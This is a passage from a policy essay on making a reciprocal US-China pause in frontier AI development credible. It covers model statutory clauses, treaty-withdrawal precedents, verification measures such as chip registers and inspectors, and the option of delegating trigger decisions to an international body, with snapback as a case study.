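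The law must also cover companies' subsidiaries and their work abroad. Sanders's data centre bill treats businesses under common control as one, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing a site among its subsidiaries. American courts generally assume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. A pause law would therefore need to explicitly cover foreign subsidiaries and computers that American companies rent abroad. Otherwise the government could keep its promise while American companies trained their next models in another country.

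### Who decides that the rival has resumed?

An automatic trigger like the one in the 1992 law would work badly for an AI pause. That law named nobody to decide whether a foreign state had tested, and under a similar AI law the president's lawyers might decide in private that a suspected training run had met the condition.

Congress could instead let the pause end only after an official certified that the rival had resumed development. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the House in July, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the president can dismiss the department's head, so giving such an official control over a pause would do little to restrain a president who wanted to end it.

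What happens if nobody certifies compliance may matter more. Under a 2015 law, the president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with its nuclear deal. President Trump declined in October 2017, which gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a fast procedure. Congress did nothing, and the deal survived. But American sanctions stayed suspended only while the president kept renewing waivers, so in May 2018 he was able to end American participation without asking Congress.

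A law could keep the pause in force until the president publicly accused China of violating it. If the pause instead lapsed unless the president regularly certified that China was still complying, the president could end it by doing nothing.

Waivers raise the same problem. If the president can exempt companies whenever it is "in the national interest", the law binds the president little more than an executive order would. By contrast, a 2025 bill on chip exports would require both the Commerce Department and Congress to approve every shipment of advanced AI chips to China, with narrow exceptions, according to congress.wiki.

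If the law has an expiry date, supporters of the pause need the House, 60 senators and the president to renew it, so 41 senators can end the pause by blocking its renewal. Under a permanent law, the same number can protect the pause by blocking repeal. But legislators might be more willing to pass a temporary law.

Finally, someone must be able to take violations to court. Members of Congress may not be able to, because a judge in 2002 dismissed a suit that 32 of them had brought over the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. A company that obeyed the pause while a competitor broke it would have a better claim, because it could show that it had lost business.

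### A model clause

A law that makes these choices might read, in plain words:

1. No American company, and no company it controls anywhere, may carry out the listed kinds of AI development, whether on its own computers or rented ones.
2. The ban starts when the president certifies that China has begun an equivalent halt. It continues until Congress ends it.
3. If the president finds that China has resumed, the president may suspend the ban for 60 days after showing the evidence to the intelligence committees. The ban then returns unless Congress votes to extend the suspension. The president may not use the same evidence twice.
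4. No official may grant any other exemption.
5. A company that has obeyed the ban may sue one that has broken it.

The table shows what a president would need in order to restart while China was still paused. Each row changes one part of the clause.

| Choice | Weaker version | What the president needs under the weaker version | What the president needs under the model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
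| Waiver | Allowed in the national interest | A signature | A false finding for 60 days, then a vote in Congress |
| If nobody certifies | The ban lapses | Nothing | A public finding against China |
| After a suspension | It continues unless Congress objects | 34 senators | A House majority and usually 60 senators |
| Expiry | The ban ends on a fixed date | 41 senators to block renewal | A House majority and usually 60 senators |
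| Companies covered | Only work inside the United States | A company willing to move its work abroad | A change in the law |
| Enforcement | Only the Justice Department can sue | An order not to enforce the ban | The same order, and no competitor willing to sue |

The third row follows from a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that Congress can generally overrule an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A suspension that continued unless Congress objected would therefore last as long as 34 senators were willing to uphold a veto. Under the model clause, the president instead needs Congress to vote for the suspension.

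### What if the rival really has cheated?

Critics could object that a law this hard to escape would keep the United States paused while China pulled ahead. Under the model clause, the president could let companies restart immediately, before Congress had debated the evidence. The law could also let companies keep their research teams and computers ready during the pause.

At the end of the 60 days, Congress might refuse to extend a justified suspension because the evidence was ambiguous or the opposition distrusted the president. The United States would then have to stop again while China continued. A longer suspension would reduce this risk but also give a dishonest president more time to build a lead on a false accusation.

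No wording of the law can remove this trade-off, because any exit open to an honest president is also open to a dishonest one. But an easier exit is not necessarily safer for the United States, because China may never pause if it thinks an American president could leave at will.

### Treaties are easier to leave than to join

A president could also promise a pause in a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or in an executive agreement, which the president can make alone. The legal form did little to prevent three American withdrawals from international agreements.

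| Agreement | How the United States joined | How it left | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Senate vote of 88 to 2 | President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 | Missile threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Senate vote of 93 to 5 | President Trump gave six months' notice in February 2019 | A Russian missile that broke the treaty |
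| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | President Barack Obama agreed to it as a political commitment | President Trump left in May 2018 without a notice period | The deal was too weak |

In each case the president withdrew without a vote in Congress. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised a country's "supreme interests", but each country could judge that for itself. Bush did not cite Russian cheating as a reason for withdrawing, and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

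The two treaties each lasted about 30 years, and the Iran deal lasted less than three. Treaties may be more durable, but three agreements chosen because the United States left them are weak evidence of that. The treaties did clearly provide six months' warning before the United States withdrew.

Congress has tried to make it harder to withdraw from a treaty. A 2019 law required the government to give Congress 120 days' notice before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. The Trump administration started to withdraw in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

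A safer arrangement would combine a treaty with an ordinary law that bans the AI work covered by the pause. If the president withdrew from the treaty, American companies would still have to obey the law until Congress repealed it. This works only if the ban does not depend on the treaty remaining in force.

### How much notice should a country give?

Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end. They mostly covered how one country could leave. Notice periods ranged from three months in New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States has used the Paris Agreement's exit clause twice, rejoining in between.

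For AI, Finke imagines NATO members and China agreeing to cap the computing power used in training. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a similar plan, with draft treaty text, that might postpone superintelligence for decades.

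Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free to resume before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period the members could still be waiting when that country started training. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied notice periods in 86 international agreements, and four months is at the 28th percentile.

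The figure depends on a single fast construction project. Finke acknowledges that construction could get faster, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

The scenario also does not cover cheating by a member. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese training run but had to wait four months before leaving the pause, China would gain four more months of work. International law generally lets one party to a two-country treaty suspend its obligations when the other seriously breaches it. A pause agreement could therefore allow immediate suspension for cheating and require four months' notice to leave for any other reason. But this would give a government in a hurry to leave another reason to accuse its rival of cheating.

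### What the law provides in late 2026

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to halt development on condition that a rival does the same. Amodei describes the main state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as transparency laws. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California already requires published frameworks and reports within 15 days (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

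These state laws could help a government learn what companies are doing, but none requires companies to pause if China does. Congress could also override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. But keeping a model off the European market would not stop its developer from training a better one elsewhere. The powers are also not reciprocal, because they do not depend on what China does.

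Of the bills in Congress, Sanders and Casar's comes closest to a pause. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The halt would apply whatever China did, and the bill treats international agreements only as a goal of American policy. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, an objection that a reciprocal clause would answer.

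Under Sanders's data centre bill, the United States would stop exporting AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The American moratorium would apply whether or not other countries passed such laws.

Other bills concern safety tests or emergency shutdowns. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The two senators were pressing for a vote in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At that point, the Senate had no timetable for voting on their bill, Sanders's proposed ban or a planned kill switch bill from Senator John Kennedy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

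Some senators have asked for reciprocity without proposing a law. In September, 17 Democrats sent President Trump a letter urging him to consider a mutual pause with China, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The letter, which Trump could legally ignore, also called for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

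## Does building the means to halt AI show a readiness to use them?

The senators who wrote to President Trump in September wanted technology that could verify an AI agreement with China, but most of it does not exist yet. If Congress passed a pause law now, the government would not know where all of the country's AI chips were or what they were being used for. *Halt infrastructure* means the registers, inspectors, equipment and procedures that would provide this information. A government has to pay for them before a pause begins, so a rival might take the spending as a sign that the government is serious about pausing.

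### What officials would need before ordering a halt

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than software or ideas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a register of who owns each chip and where it is. New chips are easier to register because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody appears to have kept a central record of them.

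Looking for secret data centres would be less reliable. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about six megawatts. Around 500 data centres worldwide can supply more than ten megawatts, so a state could hide the cluster in one of them. It might then link 20 such clusters to do the work of a single site with 100,000 chips.

Inspectors also need a limit to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for any above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site.

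Inspectors at these sites would have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could run an existing model, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large new one together. Inspectors could check the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. They could learn more by rerunning a sample of the data centre's work in a facility that both governments trusted, but building one might take years of collaboration.

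Even perfect control of large clusters would not stop small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that many chips without monitoring, so it restricts research as well.

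Scher lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying such restrictions, though some are not yet ready to use. The list includes resident auditors, AI systems that review research code, and rewards for whistleblowers. The rewards are modelled on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, and they are much easier to copy and hide than people are.

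The government would also need legal orders ready to issue. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes what happened in June when the US government improvised one. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to two of its models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and public access to one returned after 18 days. It is unsettled whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers. The order also restricted only the use of the two models, so Anthropic could still train new ones.

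The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that three members of the House published in December, would provide a firmer basis for halting AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let a government agency limit how fast companies' models improve. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

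Finally, officials and companies would need practice. In a drill, a company might stop a real training run for a week while inspectors counted the chips and confirmed that they were idle. If 100,000 chips normally earned $2 an hour each, the week would cost about $34 million. The drill would show how long it takes to stop and to restart, and a rival would be equally interested in both.

### What kind of cost is each item?

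The lead times in this table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates, except those for research checks, legal orders and drills.

| Item | Lead time | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Under 1 year | Sunk to set up, installment to keep current |
| Inspectors to count chips | Under 1 year | Installment |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer signals from known places | 2–4 years | Sunk, with some upkeep |
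| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Sunk, plus tied hands if tampering destroys the chip |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, then mass production | Reducible |
| Checks on research | Varies, and some methods are not ready | Installment |
| Legal orders | Short, once Congress has given the power | Sunk, and very small |
| Drills | After the register and inspectors are in place | Sunk |

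Most of the items are sunk or installment costs, which a government pays whether or not it keeps its promise. The installment costs would probably grow, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

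The secure processors could also tie a government's hands. Each would sit beside an AI chip in a sealed box, check what the chip was doing, and destroy it if anyone broke the seal. A government that forced open the boxes on 100,000 H100s would lose about $3 billion worth of chips at 2025 prices, and would need time to replace them. It would take this loss only if it broke its promise. But both governments would need to be sure that nobody had built in a secret way around the seal.

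Spending on chips that can run models but not train them comes closest to a reducible cost. The chips could keep today's AI services going during a pause, so a government that kept its promise would get much of the value it paid for. A government that went back to racing would have spent the money on chips that were little help in training. Scher and Thiergart warn that such chips may be extremely difficult to make, because a skilled state could find ways to train models on them anyway.

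### What AI workers asked Washington to build

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of AI companies, asks only that Washington back international work on the tools and rules (in effect, halt infrastructure) that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI development.

The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July and 1,324 a few days later, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a count from the first evening, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, about 10% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Meta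 was divided, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories that same day for talking too much about "doom".

The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) collected the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". Other critics suspected the largest companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

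Catalini's question is a good argument against slowing down alone, but the signatories want tools that would let countries slow down together. The signatories do not explain why China would agree to use these tools. Sinofsky's point is stronger than it looks, because companies could start on some of this work, such as registering their own chips or paying for a drill, without giving up their lead. Anthropic took a step in this direction in September by promising outside evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

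Other critics thought the statement too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft agreement, called it "softpedaling". He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Tim Fist pointed out that the statement does not specify what form an intervention should take. This vagueness helped to attract signatures, but it also limits what Beijing could learn if Washington granted the request, because Washington could fund almost any research on AI oversight and claim to have met it.

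So far the White House has moved towards oversight of companies, but not towards a pause. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These auditors might later train or join a corps of government inspectors. But the companies will hire them to check model safety, and a foreign government would have little reason to trust the auditors' word that training had stopped.

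### Which governments would the spending screen out?

A president could offer China a reciprocal pause, expect a refusal, and take credit at home for having tried. A government that wanted only this credit would have little reason to spend years preparing for a pause. If a government had built the register and trained the inspectors before making the offer, Beijing could be somewhat more confident that it wanted China to accept.

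The money alone would be weak evidence of readiness to halt AI, because it would be small beside what is at stake. A thousand inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year. That is less than a two-thousandth of the roughly $650 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned, in early 2026, to spend that year, much of it on data centres and chips.

A government that imposed a full register on the powerful chip industry would give up political support as well as the price of the software, and a rival may learn more from the political sacrifice. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to make sure officials can verify where advanced chips end up. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said that Nvidia,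 a member of the association, had privately told him it could do what the bill required, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Paying for a chip register and inspectors would not screen out a government that planned to pause and then cheat. Such a government needs the pause to begin, so it would willingly pay for both. It could even benefit from designing the register, because it would know which chips were missing.

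Letting in the rival's inspectors is a better test. A government that means to cheat has more to lose from inspectors than a sincere one, because they might catch it. But a sincere government might still refuse them solely because verification could leak sensitive information, a risk the draft agreement acknowledges. Refusing inspectors would therefore be weaker evidence of bad faith than inviting them would be of good faith.

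### Making a pause cheaper

Halt infrastructure may matter most because it makes a pause less disruptive. Without it, the surest way to show that chips are not training a new model is to switch them off, which would deprive hospitals, companies and everyone else of the AI services that run on them. If inspectors could confirm that the chips were only running existing models, those services could continue.

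In the game from the first section, a government that got 4 from racing alone and 3 from a shared pause would race even if it was certain that its rival would stop. Suppose keeping AI services running raised the value of a shared pause to 4.5. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is now worth 4.5*p* and racing is still worth 1 + 3*p*. The government would prefer to pause if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to pause.

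The equipment changes what the government itself wants, because it makes a pause less harmful to it. The rival can see this, so the effect does not depend on the rival reading a signal correctly. The drawback is that chips still running are easier to return to training. If a company only had to reconnect its groups of chips, the threat to resume would be more believable, which would weaken the promise to stay paused.

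### The same tools can serve other aims

A rival will also ask what else the tools are for, because other uses lower the net cost of buying them. In the earlier worked example, a sunk cost of 5 screened out a bluffer who would gain only 3 from being trusted. If the equipment were also worth 4 to the bluffer for catching smugglers, its net cost would be only 1, and the bluffer would buy it.

The US government wants to locate chips mainly to catch smugglers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location checks as a way to enforce American export controls. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips they believe reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed his earlier claim to have counted every chip Nvidia sent to Megaspeed, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

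The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require security measures on chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It would not cover chips that stay in American data centres, which a pause would have to cover first. Rehman also points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which would give a cheat time to move chips before each visit. In November, lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

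Some measures proposed to help verify an agreement could look hostile to Beijing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that tighter export controls would make an agreement easier to check, because fewer countries would have large numbers of AI chips. They also note that strong export controls and good security might let the United States control frontier AI through its own laws, without an agreement. A Chinese official could not tell from the controls alone whether the United States was preparing for an agreement or planning to do without one. TechRadar reported that Beijing has already described American calls for a slowdown as coming from a "Cold War playbook".

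Scher's list of research checks includes lie detectors, undercover operations and software that monitors employees' computers, and he acknowledges that some of the options may prove undesirable. A government that already watches its citizens closely might want these tools for use at home even if it didn't intend to pause AI. So if China built a system for monitoring its AI researchers, American officials would learn little about whether it was ready to pause.

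Each government could therefore look for features that are useful mainly for a pause. Washington could register chips at home as well as abroad, and let Chinese inspectors check the register against manufacturers' sales records. The two countries could also develop equipment together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how they might do this in a way both trusted, but caution that the methods vary in maturity. Joint work would be slower, but neither government would have to worry that the other had secretly built in a flaw.

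### How the United States learned to live without nuclear tests

After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, it paid both to manage without tests and to stay able to resume them. In 1993 it began the *stockpile stewardship* programme, in which the weapons laboratories use computer models and experiments to check that existing weapons still work. President Clinton also set a goal of being able to test within 24 to 36 months of deciding to. In 1995 he made American support for the test ban treaty conditional on maintaining both the programme and the ability to resume testing.

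Stewardship made it easier for the United States to refrain from nuclear testing, and halt infrastructure might likewise make it easier to pause AI. The programme helped to keep the arsenal reliable beyond the ten years that Hazel O'Leary's experts had vouched for. It also resembles a reducible cost, which is a cost that shrinks if the promise is kept, because a substitute for testing is more useful to the United States if it does not test.

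Keeping the Nevada site ready supported the opposite option, a return to nuclear testing. But other governments could not easily separate spending on test readiness from spending on maintaining weapons without tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010, the Congressional Research Service reports. It pays for readiness through other programmes, including one for research, technology and engineering. It requested $4.2 billion for that programme for 2026, $1.1 billion more than it had requested the year before. *Subcritical* experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, produce data on ageing weapons and also keep staff in practice for a real test. The United States had carried out 34 of them between the start of the moratorium and August 2025.

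Some foreign governments doubted that this work showed only restraint. India refused to sign the test ban treaty in 1996, partly because the nuclear powers could still improve their weapons in laboratories. American officials have been just as suspicious of other countries. The Pentagon has reported that China may be preparing to operate its Lop Nur test site year-round, and presents this as part of a Chinese nuclear build-up, although the United States also keeps its own test site ready.

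The preparation time may have been more reassuring than the budget. A country that needs two or three years to prepare a test is unlikely to surprise anyone, although a president could shorten that time by declaring an emergency and waiving safety and environmental rules. A government that paused AI but kept its chips powered and its researchers together could restart much faster, so its rival would have less warning.

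The closest equivalent of stewardship for AI would be making existing models safer and more useful, so that people needed new ones less. A government could fund this work before any agreement, and would benefit more from it if the pause lasted. Some of the research might also help build stronger models, just as laboratory work on old weapons can help design new ones.

### What new data centres tell a rival

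A Chinese official looking for signs of an American pause would see far more construction of data centres than preparation to stop. In January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. In September 2026, he told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar.

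Private companies pay for most of these data centres, so the spending does not directly reveal what the government intends. But many of the companies expect to earn their money back by training and selling more powerful models. A pause would put that money at risk, which gives investors a reason to oppose it. A government that helps to arrange the investment therefore makes its own promise to stop harder to believe.

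A country that had paused training of new models might still build data centres in good faith, because it expected demand for today's AI services to keep rising. To tell whether the sites were meant for training, its rival would need to know how companies had designed them. A government could require new data centres to have slow connections between groups of chips, along with space for inspectors and their cameras. Companies would resist the slow connections most, because these would make the sites much less useful for training.

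## Should an international body decide when the pause starts and ends?

Inspectors and cameras could show what a data centre was doing, but somebody would still have to decide whether that broke the agreement. If each government decided for itself, a leader who wanted to restart could announce that the rival had cheated. An outside body could make that decision instead.

### Why give a decision away?

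The argument comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government free to choose the best policy at every moment can do worse than one that must follow a rule. In the standard example, a government promises low inflation, and workers agree their wages for the year on that basis. The government then has a reason to let prices rise faster than it promised, because this makes labour cheaper and raises employment. Workers come to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

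Suppose each point of unexpected inflation is worth 4 to the government, and the harm from a further point equals the current inflation rate. The government will let inflation rise to 4%, where the gain and the harm are equal. Workers can predict this, so they expect 4%, and the government gains nothing.

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who minds inflation more than the public does. A banker who minds it four times as much would stop at 1% inflation, and workers would expect 1%. But this banker would also do too little to protect jobs when, for example, the price of oil jumped. A body with the power to end an AI pause would likewise need to be more cautious than the governments, or at least to gain nothing from a restart. It might then keep the pause going after the pause stopped being useful.

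Governments also delegate decisions to get expert help, save time or avoid blame, according to *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002). If a government delegates in order to commit itself, Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect it to grant wider powers and keep fewer ways to overrule the result. They also cite the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's distinction between an ordinary agent, whom a government can direct and correct, and a *trustee*, who holds a power more or less permanently and can use it against the government that granted it. The European Commission acts as a trustee when it enforces competition rules, because only the EU's courts or a treaty change can reverse its decisions.

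A body meant to make a pause believable has to be a trustee for whichever decision the government would most like to control.

Majone (1998) argues in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that the need for credibility is probably the main reason governments now delegate. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly 30 American states set up commissions to regulate utilities, which cities had usually done before. Some historians think the states wanted to reassure companies, which had reason to fear that a city would force prices down once they had laid their pipes. A country that stops AI development before its rival is in a similar position, because it gives something up before the rival decides whether to keep its word.

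### What changes between rival states

American states could take this power from cities because the states had authority over the cities, but nobody has such authority over the United States or China. An international body would depend on both governments for money and access to data centres, and no court could make either government obey it.

An international body could not prevent a restart, but it could increase the political damage to a president who ordered one. In the invented survey results from an earlier section, a president lost 20 points of approval by restarting, but only six after making an accusation that nobody could settle. If voters trusted an outside body to settle it, a president who made a false accusation would again face the larger loss. The holder of chips in escrow could also use the body's findings to decide when to keep them.

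Congress could go further and forbid the president to suspend a pause law unless the body had found a violation. American courts might object. In 2006 a federal appeals court considered the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The court refused to treat later decisions by the treaty's members as binding American law, partly because it was concerned about handing lawmaking power to an international body.

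An international body would probably add more credibility to China's promise than to America's. American courts, journalists and opposition politicians can contradict a president who misstates the facts, while Chinese institutions have much less freedom to contradict Xi Jinping.

### Four powers, and who holds them now

A government can delegate four powers separately: collecting data, finding that somebody has broken the rules, declaring that a trigger has been met, and imposing the consequence. A trigger is a condition that starts, suspends or ends the pause. A finding that somebody has broken the rules need not be a trigger, because the two sides might agree to continue the pause after a minor violation. The pause could also end without a violation, because AI had become safe enough.

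The table shows who holds each power in four existing arrangements.

| Arrangement | Collects data | Finds a violation | Declares the trigger met | Imposes the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | The organisation's staff | Each government for itself | Nobody | Governments |
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency's board, by vote | The board, by reporting the case to the UN Security Council | Mainly the Security Council |
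| Chemical weapons in Syria | Inspectors | A team of investigators | Member states, by vote | Member states, or the Security Council |
| Iran nuclear deal | IAEA inspectors | Any country still in the deal could allege one | Nobody, because 30 days' inaction was enough | Governments, once UN sanctions returned |

Governments have delegated least to the test ban organisation. Its staff in Vienna run a worldwide network of instruments and send the results to governments, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to those governments. Even if the staff had been sure that the tremors of June 2020 came from a Chinese nuclear test, they would have had no authority to accuse China.

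At the IAEA, inspectors report what they find and a board of 35 countries votes on whether it amounts to a violation. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The board did not formally find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005, and it reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. Inspections took up some of that time, but the board also delayed because several governments hoped that Iran would agree to limits if it held back.

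In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where no country has a veto, then voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation's own staff the power to assign blame. In April 2020 its new team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine three years earlier. A year later, members imposed a mild penalty by suspending Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

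### The Iran deal's reversed veto

The countries that negotiated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal foresaw that Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions if Iran broke it. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, the old sanctions would therefore return 30 days after a country in the deal notified the Council of serious non-compliance, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so this procedure, which diplomats called *snapback*, let a single government bring the sanctions back but not block their return.

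The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after President Trump left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said the American notice was invalid because the United States no longer took part in the deal, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* quotes a statement that cites this as a precedent for doing nothing when the Council is divided.

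Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, but their right to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025. They gave notice on 28 August. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. They later said Iran had not engaged seriously, while Iran's foreign minister said it had made good proposals.

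On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return until April 2026, with nine members voting against it, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). Both proposals fell well short of the nine votes required to pass, so nobody needed to use a veto. The provisions of six earlier resolutions came back into force on the evening of 27 September, New York time, according to a UN note reproduced in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025).

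Iran argued that the three European countries had in effect abandoned the deal themselves and so lost the right to use snapback. It also said they had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes (IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* summarises its letters to the UN). Russia and China agreed with Iran that the sanctions had not returned.

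The disagreement continued in June 2026, after Israel and the United States had attacked Iran and Iran had struck its neighbours. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes a meeting at which Russia and China voted against discussing the matter. Eleven members outvoted them, but the committee that was supposed to oversee the sanctions could not deliver its regular report. Liberia proposed that UN staff report to the Council until its members resolved the dispute.

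Snapback worked as intended insofar as Russia and China could not stop the UN from restoring the sanctions. The European Union and Britain then reimposed their own. But these two permanent members of the Security Council could still refuse to recognise the restored UN sanctions and obstruct the people meant to supervise them. The Europeans also had to act by October because their power to trigger snapback would then expire, so a right to suspend an AI pause should last as long as the pause does.

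Snapback would not work unchanged for a pause between two countries, because the default outcome would apply whenever they disagreed. If the pause ended 30 days after an accusation unless both governments voted to keep it, either could end it by accusing the other and voting no. If the pause continued unless both voted to end it, a government that was cheating could vote no and keep its rival formally bound. A third party would therefore need the casting vote.

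Hostile governments have accepted such an arrangement before. After the hostage crisis of 1979–81, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in The Hague with three American judges, three Iranian judges and three from other countries. It settled thousands of claims and paid successful American claimants from an account that began with $1 billion of Iranian money. But the tribunal dealt with debts and contracts, and neither government risked losing a lead in a vital technology by accepting its decisions.

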